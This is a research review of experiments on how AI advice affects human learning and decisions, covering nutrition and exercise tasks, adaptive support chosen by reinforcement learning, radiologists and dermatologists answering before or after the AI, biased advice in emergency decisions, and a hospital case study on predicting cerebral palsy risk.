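Contractor and Reyes (2026) reviewed trials of this kind in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and put the GPT Base group's loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

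### Testing people without the AI

A good experiment on learning has three stages. Participants first take a test without help. They then practise with a randomly assigned kind of support. Finally, they take another test without help, with new questions that require the same knowledge.

Researchers use the first test to account for what people already knew. One group has to practise without AI, because people usually get better at a task just by doing it. The final questions have to be new, or people could remember the answers.

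The final test should ideally come days or weeks later, since people can repeat a fact they have just read and forget it within days. The timing may change the result. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 69 young beginners learned programming, some with an AI that wrote code. Those with the AI scored 1.67 standard deviations higher during training but 0.05 lower on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they scored 0.41 higher on one kind of task, though with so few learners that lead could be due to chance.

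### Learning facts about food

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used the three-stage design to test whether people learn from an AI's advice without trying to. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. For each of eight facts, participants answered one question before the support, one with it and one after it.

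The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

A person whose score rises from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides the change by the first score instead, so the result can't go below −1.

Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each compared one form of AI support with two kinds of feedback without AI. In one kind, people answered and then learned only whether they were right. In the other, they also got a one-sentence explanation. Every participant went through all three conditions, with different facts in each.

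| AI support | Gain with the AI's help | Later unaided gain | Unaided gain after right-or-wrong feedback | Unaided gain after feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI support helped people while they had it. But seeing a recommendation led to no more learning than right-or-wrong feedback did, whether or not people had answered first. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning, and repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result.

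Gajos and Mamykina think that people who see an answer can act on it without taking in the reasons, whereas people who see only the reasons have to work out the answer. That was easy here because there were only two meals to choose from, so a reason like "Avocados are a significant source of fat" was nearly enough to identify the answer. It was much harder for the people in the house-price study who saw evidence for a hidden prediction.

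The second experiment is the most informative about cognitive forcing. In two of its conditions, people answered first and then read the same explanation. They learned a lot when the explanation came with a verdict on their answer (0.35), but very little when it came with a recommendation from an AI that they knew could be wrong (0.12). Answering first wasn't enough to make people learn from the explanation. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback than to optional advice, or may trust human experts more. People with the AI also had to decide whether to change their answer, which could have distracted them from the fact they were reading.

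The AI was always right, which makes the two poor results more convincing because even correct recommendations taught people little. But this leaves open what people learn from false explanations. Someone who works hard to make sense of one might remember the error better than someone who skims the explanation.

The test also came within minutes, since half the paid participants finished the whole quiz in six minutes or less. Arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise, so some of the learning may have come from the arrows. People high in Need for Cognition gained more from explanations alone than other people did (0.39 against 0.26).

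### Explaining a likely mistake

A tool can make people think about the reasons by withholding its recommendation, or by giving it with an explanation that addresses what the person probably believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that predicts people's likely answer and explains why the AI's is better.

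The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for an imaginary person. Natalie, for instance, is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists every reason the AI chose pilates. In the contrastive explanation, the user reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

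To predict the likely answer, the researchers first gave each exercise points for how well it suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences. They then estimated two sets of weights for those points, one from an exercise scientist's rankings and one from choices that members of the public had made without help. The score for an exercise is

score = sum of (weight × how well the exercise fits on that point)

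A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works for Natalie:

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Score with public weights (3 and 1) | Score with expert weights (2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance training | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Pilates | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The public weights favour resistance training, while the expert weights favour pilates. To decide what to explain, the tool subtracts one exercise's scores from the other's, using the expert weights. Pilates is 0.8 behind on muscle and 2.0 ahead on flexibility, so the explanation should concentrate on flexibility. GPT-4 then turns these differences into sentences.

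The tool predicts the wrong answer an average person is most likely to give. It has no information about what any particular user thinks, so someone who would have chosen pilates anyway still reads why resistance training is worse.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone answered five questions without AI, then 14 with the support assigned to their group, then five more without AI. A simulated AI was right on 71.4% of the 14 middle questions.

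| Support | Right answers with support | Right answers on the unaided test | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% | – |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | Not compared here | 41% | 54% |
| Own answer first, then a contrast with it | 57% | 43% | 59% |

The unaided scores account for people's scores on the first test. Contrasts with a predicted answer led to significantly better scores than ordinary explanations, without making people less accurate during practice. The eight-point difference is less than half a question on a five-question test. Contrasts with a random answer led to lower scores than contrasts with a predicted one, but the difference was not quite significant, so it isn't certain that the prediction mattered. Contrastive explanations also covered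 only the points on which two exercises differed, and people may have learned more from them partly because they were shorter.

The last group in the table is close to the "answer first, then critique" design. These people scored no higher than people whose explanations were based on a guess about the average person, even though theirs addressed their own answers. They also didn't score significantly higher than people with ordinary explanations, and they felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast before answering. The experiment had no group that answered first and then saw an ordinary explanation, so it can't separate the effect of answering first from the effect of the critique.

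Answering first also did not reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation of why the user is wrong is more persuasive than a general one, and that this cancelled the benefit of answering first. Many participants may also have agreed with the AI's simulated mistakes because they would have made the same mistakes themselves. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong answer that the public was most likely to choose and contrasted it with another wrong answer.

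The comparison with no AI is weaker evidence than the comparisons between kinds of explanation. The researchers removed AI-group participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they don't describe doing this in the group without AI. That could make the AI groups look better, although adjusting for first-test scores should reduce the problem.

### Choosing the support for each question

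If different people and questions call for different help, software could learn which kind to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a similar task, in which people chose between two sets of exercises. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. "Offline" means it learns from records of past sessions, so nobody has to use the system while it is still making early mistakes.

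The situation, or state, is what the software knows when a question comes up. Here it had five parts:

- whether the person was high or low in Need for Cognition
- which concept the question tested, such as safety or the person's goal
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done on that concept so far
- how much the person knew at the start

The concept had four possible values and every other variable had two, which makes 64 states. The action was the kind of help the software gave: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

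The reward tells the software what to aim for:

reward = (1 − λ) × right now + λ × right later

"Right now" is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. "Right later" is defined the same way for a later unaided question on the same concept. The software optimizes only for the current decision when λ is 0 and only for learning when λ is 1.

The software keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each state. After every recorded question, it adjusts the estimate:

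new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next question − old estimate)

Here α sets how large each adjustment is, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The researchers set γ to 0 for accuracy and 0.99 for learning. Once the estimates settle, the software always chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The policy was trained on data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen help. Those 3,408 answers average about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. The measure of learning relied on even less data, with only one question per concept on each test.

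The system gave different help depending on what it was rewarded for. The version rewarded for accuracy usually gave a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and no help when the AI was wrong. For people low in Need for Cognition, it also offered the button when the AI was wrong. This had much the same effect as giving no help, because they pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

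The version designed to promote learning withheld help less often, and its choices did not depend on whether the AI was right. This makes sense for this task because the explanation contained a true fact about exercise even when the recommendation was wrong. For people low in Need for Cognition, it favoured explanations alone. For the others, its first choice was often a recommendation with an explanation.

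The researchers then tested these versions on new people in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. Those who used the version designed for accuracy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In each experiment, one of the two Need for Cognition groups also outperformed the AI, in one case answering 75% of questions correctly, compared with the AI's 71.4%. But the software had information about when the AI was wrong, so it could withhold bad advice. A real tool would have to rely on the model's confidence alone.

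Aiming for learning was much less successful. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version. But they learned no more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation, so the result may mean only that they learned less from the accuracy version because it withheld information. People high in Need for Cognition learned about the same with every version. In the second experiment, the learning version had no clear advantage for either group. The researchers had cut the practice questions from seven to five per concept to make room for a longer test, which left people less to learn from.

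In the second experiment, however, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also over-relied on the AI more. Under the habit account, they should have over-relied less, since people who think more about an explanation should catch more of its mistakes. But a person can study a misleading explanation carefully and still believe it. A design that teaches people more may therefore lead to worse decisions while they are learning.

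### Attempts, feedback and time

A person who tries a problem before getting help may learn from the attempt, from the feedback that follows, or from spending longer on the problem. Many designs combine all three.

There is little evidence that answering first is enough by itself to improve learning. In the nutrition experiments, people who immediately saw a recommendation and explanation gained 0.02 more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback, while people who answered first gained 0.04 less. These figures come from different groups of participants, but they don't suggest a benefit from answering first. In the exercise experiment, people who answered before seeing a contrast learned no more than people who saw one immediately.

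Contractor and Reyes summarise a related trial by Fischer and colleagues (2025), in which 334 students in Berlin read about economics. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some could use it only after ten minutes of reading alone, and some had only the textbook. On an unaided exam, the first group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the textbook group. The second group scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, which was not significant. Reading alone is not the same as attempting a problem, and the second group also had less time with the tutor, but the trial does not support the idea that a delay before help improves learning.

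Some recent trials require learners to attempt a problem before getting help. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a mathematics tutor that students could use only after trying each problem. A design like this can show how much the attempt itself helps only if another group uses the same tutor without having to try first.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a seven-week trial that varied the feedback students got after attempting a question. It ran on Eedi, an online mathematics platform for schools. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, one group saw fixed hints and the other began a chat with a tutor. Since everyone had tried the question, any difference between the groups should come from the help they got afterwards. However, students in both groups could also ask for tutoring whenever they liked, so the comparison is imperfect.

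The nutrition experiments give the strongest evidence for feedback. People who answered and were then told only whether they were right gained between 0.14 and 0.19, while those who also got a one-sentence explanation gained between 0.32 and 0.35.

The effect of time spent is harder to isolate, because AI often makes people finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students on a commercial mathematics platform spent less time on problems and learned less after ChatGPT appeared. The study is observational, comparing problems that are easier to hand to a chatbot with ones that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. A study of Chinese secondary students, also in Contractor and Reyes's review, found that AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on homework. The losses were mainly among the fastest finishers. This is consistent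 with students learning less because they spent less time, although students who rush may differ in other ways.

People may also give up sooner once they are used to getting help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on fractions either alone, with a panel of tips, or with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints, answers or full solutions. When they later worked without AI, those who had used it persisted less and did worse. Their pay didn't depend on right answers, so people had less reason to keep trying.

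To rule out differences in total study time, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the computer rooms, and both groups spent about 33 minutes. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56.3% right and those with AI scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, scores were lower and the difference was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

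Cheating may explain part of the first difference, since more students in the AI rooms broke the rules during that test. No one broke them on the test a week later, which is another advantage of a delayed test.

This result is more favourable to ordinary chatbots than the Turkish trial's, even though nobody had to attempt anything first. One likely reason is what students asked the AI to do. In the essay experiment, 61% of AI users used it only to help them understand or improve their own work, and a week later they scored 0.24 standard deviations above students without AI. The 9% who used it only to do the work for them scored 0.24 below. That second group had fewer than ten people, and students chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

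Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers changed how people used the same AI tool, for example by making it withhold answers, giving people written guidance or requiring them to take notes. In four of the six, the change raised people's unaided scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in whole questions but did not improve their exam results.

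## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Apart from a few groups such as the blood-bank technologists, most participants in these experiments were online volunteers who did an unfamiliar task for a small payment. A radiologist knows far more about her task, so she can check the AI's answer against her own knowledge, and she has a reason to do so because she is accountable for a missed tumour. She may also use the same software on thousands of scans, and over that time she may learn where it fails or start to ignore it.

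To control what professionals see and when, researchers usually have to take them away from their patients. Researchers can instead observe professionals working with patients, but then the decision-support designs are not randomly assigned.

### Radiologists who read before or after the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the human-first order on specialists doing a task from their own work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, with a median of nine years' experience, looked at 40 X-rays of dogs. They marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent on every X-ray, making 1,320 judgements per person.

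Eleven of them saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight marked their findings first, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise them. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, and the screen marked findings at 60% or higher with a red triangle. The researchers took the correct answers from earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had seen it.

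| | AI-first | Human-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% | – |
| Share of flagged findings marked present | 71% | 65% | – |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Real findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Absent findings marked present | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% | – |

The AI-first group agreed with the AI more often (p = 0.04) and marked more of the flagged findings (p = 0.07). The researchers had decided to treat any p-value below 0.1 as significant, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

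Findings close to the 60% cut-off give better evidence of anchoring. Confidence of 59% means almost the same as confidence of 61%, but radiologists saw a triangle only for the second. The AI-first group marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it. The human-first group marked 25% and 40%. That group had marked nearly everything before seeing a triangle, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects differences in the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are a fairer estimate of the triangle's influence.

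Seeing the AI's output first had almost no effect for findings that need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group marked it 67% of the time and the human-first group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the serious findings, which fits the effort account. However, they thought of this analysis only after seeing the results.

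The human-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The lay people in Chen and colleagues' experiment deferred to the AI far more often. In the terms of advice research, the radiologists gave the AI's advice a weight close to zero, even though the AI was slightly more accurate than they were.

Because they revised so little, their final answers were nearly the same as unaided readings. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to comparing readings with and without the AI, and the AI appears to have added about one point of accuracy.

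But accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate, better than either group. The rates of missed findings and false alarms are more informative, but they also barely differed between the groups.

For findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, the human-first group was 94% accurate, 2 points below the AI-first group's 96%. When it was wrong, the human-first group was 66% accurate, 4 points above the AI-first group's 62%. By the break-even calculation used for the meal experiment, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time, and this one was right 94% of the time. The 4-point gain also may not be real,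 because it is no larger than the margin of error on the human-first figure alone.

### Time, confidence and annoyance

Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow people down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The fastest radiologist took about a minute and the slowest more than six, so with 19 people the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

The groups differed more in how they responded to disagreement with the AI. For each finding, the radiologists could say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in their daily work. When they saw something the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so these results depend on a few people. But they suggest that answering first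 has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. A radiologist who treats disagreement as a warning may ask a colleague who catches the mistake, even if she doesn't change her own answer.

The radiologists' estimates of how likely a finding was showed no comparable difference. Both groups gave an average probability of about 76% to findings that they had marked and the AI had not.

People in the human-first group also liked the AI less. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 2.5 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group, though measured times showed no such difference. The gap in how often the two groups found it useful was below 10 percentage points for the first five images and as large as 30 for the last five. Forty images is limited evidence about repeated use, but a widening gap matters to a hospital that wants its staff to keep consulting the tool. Fogliato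 and colleagues think the radiologists resented having to reopen a reading they had just finished.

No real dog's care depended on the experiment, and the radiologists had a single X-ray instead of the several views and the animal's history they would normally have. In a clinic, they might take more care or have less time to do so.

### Doctors and lay people looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in much larger groups. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, typed up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images. The AI was right on 10 of each lay person's 12 images and on about 79% of the physicians' cases.

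In half the conditions, the human-first ones, participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. In the AI-first conditions, they made a diagnosis with the suggestion visible, then reconsidered it after the suggestion disappeared. Both groups therefore had two attempts, whereas many studies of answering first do not control for the number of attempts.

After the second attempt, the order made no significant difference to accuracy in either experiment. For lay people, the confidence interval rules out an effect of more than about 3 points in either direction. For doctors, the interval runs from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so a difference large enough to matter in a clinic could have gone undetected.

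Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, and they recommend the human-first order. The results in the main text support this claim only weakly. The study counted participants as "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average with the AI-first order, but the difference was not significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that also got written explanations from a language model.

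This measure of deference also partly reflects lack of skill. Each lay person saw only two images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who is wrong 30% of the time without help would misjudge both about 9% of the time by chance, and more often if those images were harder. She would then count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI. This would help explain why deferential participants had been less accurate on their own.

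Expertise seemed to matter more than the order of answer and advice. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points, depending on the explanation. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues call them resilient.

But the doctors' task was so hard that their accuracy could not fall much. Their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. If a doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, her score stayed at zero, though she had been misled. Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer test of expertise. The students followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher than among the doctors.

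Written explanations gave lay people the largest gain when the AI was right (13.4 points, against 8.6 for a bare prediction) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points, against 14.6). Doctors improved less with written explanations than with the other three kinds of support, though that difference could be due to chance.

### When the advice is biased

An AI can also be biased in a way that people can't see in any single case. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm advised them, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

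When the biased algorithm gave a descriptive flag without an instruction, people made the decisions they would have made anyway. They may have weighed the flags sensibly, or they may have ignored them. If they ignored them, they would ignore useful flags too. The result supports changing what a tool shows, as Miller proposes, though a flag is much simpler than evidence for and against an option.

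Cognitive forcing seems to have worked less well against the same kind of problem. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, with 373 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and the failure was clearest among people low in Need for Cognition. They don't mention whether the participants were clinicians, so the result can't count as evidence about professionals. It does resemble the hint in the meal experiment that forcing is more helpful to people who enjoy thinking.

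Forcing might fail here because the unfairness appears only when someone compares many cases. A person who stops to think about a meal can see that the AI has overlooked the rice, but someone considering a single patient may find the recommendation to call the police reasonable, even after careful thought.

### Second readers and concurrent readers

In radiology, one form of the human-first order is second-reader mode, in which the radiologist reads the scan before the software shows its marks. In concurrent mode, the marks are on the screen while she reads. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that developers have validated most commercial tools in these two modes. When the guide appeared, no tool had a licence to act as a first reader, with the radiologist checking only the tool's results.

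Much of the research concerns lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancers. The two modes can produce different results. Suppose, for example, that a set of scans contains 100 nodules and that a radiologist working alone would find 78 of them. The software marks 80 nodules, 68 that she would also find and 12 that she would miss.

As a second reader, the software shows her the 12 nodules after she has finished. If she accepts 10 of them, her total is 88. In concurrent mode she might accept the same marks, which gives her 78, but she still has to search for the 20 nodules the software missed. Alone she would have found 10 of these. If the marks make her search less carefully and she finds only 5, her total is 83. In this mode she also reads the scan only once, instead of going back over it.

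The two modes also affect false alarms differently. In second-reader mode, a radiologist mainly uses the AI's marks to add findings, so her false alarms will usually rise unless she also deletes some of her own findings. The veterinary radiologists made more additions than deletions. Of their 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and 18 removed one that it had not. In concurrent mode, she may dismiss a shadow that she would otherwise have reported because the AI did not mark it, which could prevent a false alarm or cause her to miss a cancer.

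According to the European guide, several studies found concurrent reading quicker than second reading, with only minimally poorer performance, but the evidence is limited, the results vary, and many studies compared a single task. Such studies may not predict the time saved in ordinary work. Someone searching only for nodules can use the marks to go straight to them, while a radiologist who must also check the heart, bones and airways still has to look at the rest of the scan. Fogliato and colleagues' participants had 33 findings to consider, and the AI-first order saved them no measurable time.

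More studies have compared concurrent reading with no software. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review of chest imaging, lists 12 that measured sensitivity, the share of abnormalities that doctors find. Sensitivity rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. Eight also measured specificity, the share of healthy cases that doctors clear. Specificity rose in five and fell in three.

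In one of these studies, by Kozuka and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 68% to 85% but specificity fell from 92% to 83%. In another, by Kim and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 74% to 82% and specificity from 89% to 98%. Finding more disease therefore doesn't always mean more false alarms. But these comparisons can't show whether it is better for doctors to see the software's marks before or after making their own judgment, because the doctors without software never saw any marks.

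A British lung-screening trial illustrates the trade-off when people make the marks. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, radiologists read 369 CT scans either independently or with nodules that a radiographer had already marked. When they had the marks, they reviewed the marked nodules and then looked for others.

| Averages for the radiologists | Independent | With a radiographer's marks |
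|---|---|---|
| Nodules found | 77.5% | 90.8% |
| False detections per scan | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Minutes per scan | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The scans contained 694 nodules, or 1.9 per scan. Finding 13 percentage points more of them means about 0.25 extra nodules per scan, alongside 0.27 extra false detections, so each additional real nodule came with roughly one additional false one. Many radiologists would accept that in cancer screening, as long as follow-up scans are available. But they may treat a trained colleague's marks differently from a program's, so the trial is only an analogy for software. The radiographers' time also costs money, whereas software adds little to the cost of each further scan.

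The time saved also depends on the case. The European guide reports that in breast screening, AI shortened reading time for normal images and slightly lengthened it for abnormal ones. Most screening images are normal, so AI should save time overall. The guide also describes a study by Muller and colleagues of 40 chest scans, in which an AI tool did not increase reading time and led to extra findings that needed action in five of the scans.

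In daily use, people may not read in the order that a tool's official mode prescribes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software for finding lung nodules, describes one older second-reader system that sends its marks to the hospital's image archive, where radiologists view them alongside the ordinary scan. Unless the archive hides the marks, a radiologist in a hurry could open them first. Another product in the review works in either mode. A hospital that wants the human-first order may have to build it into the software, as Fogliato and colleagues did with their button, and accept that some staff will dislike it.

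### Eighteen months in a Norwegian hospital

Experiments can compare designs, but they reveal little about why a clinic takes up one tool and abandons another. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* followed a development team for 18 months as they introduced a model at a hospital in Trondheim. The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tested it on nine infants. A researcher spent 73 hours watching them at work, and the study also draws on eight interviews with the developers and ten of their meetings.

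The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the team gave them a version that showed a percentage with no explanation, and waited to see what they would ask.

The model put the first infant's risk at 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. The second infant worried them slightly, but the model again estimated 1%. One clinician, called Hanne in the study, then asked to see what the model had seen in the video, rather than how it worked, because she wanted to find out whether it was thinking as she was.

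The developers found a way to answer her by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician had noticed worrying movements in a video that her two colleagues thought looked normal. She replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen, until they saw the movements too. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts where it was high. The graph satisfied the clinicians without the technical explanations of the model's inner workings that the developers had expected to need.

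The study calls such needs "evaluative requirements", meaning what a system must show people and let them do so that they can test their own judgement against its output. It takes the idea from Miller's framework, but the tool is not fully evaluative AI because it gives a single risk score. The hospital allowed the team to reveal the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the tool worked much more like a second reader, with marks on a video instead of a scan.

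For the eighth infant, the model put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely. The veterinary radiologists seldom reconsidered after a disagreement. Hanne may have had more reason to because a graph pointed her to particular seconds of video. She also had only one infant to consider, while the radiologists had 33 findings on each of 40 images.

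Observation was the right method for learning what would make the tool useful. Interviews alone would not have revealed the value of the graph, because the clinicians judged movements by eye and found it hard to put their reasoning into words. The fieldwork also showed that replaying video and explaining disagreements takes longer than accepting a number, so a hospital that buys such a tool to save time may be disappointed.

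When the model gave the third infant an 8% risk, most of it from the end of the video, Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy. She said they could now compare what they saw with what the model had detected. But the graph shows only when the predicted risk rose, and the model may have been responding to something other than the fist. The study acknowledges that clinicians who believe a model reasons as they do may trust it too much, and may blame themselves when its prediction differs from theirs.

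The people involved had reasons to want the tool to succeed. Two of the study's four authors were also informants, although the other two collected and analysed the data. The hospital, the university and one of the authors may profit if the tool goes on sale.

Nine infants are far too few to measure accuracy. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a program that called every infant low-risk would also have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. Clinicians usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is between one and two years old. The study doesn't report what happened to the eighth infant, so the 76% may have been a false alarm or an early warning. To find out how often the graph helps clinicians reach the right answer, researchers would have to record their assessments before and after they see it, then wait for the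 diagnoses. At one case in ten, they would need about 500 infants to include 50 with cerebral palsy.
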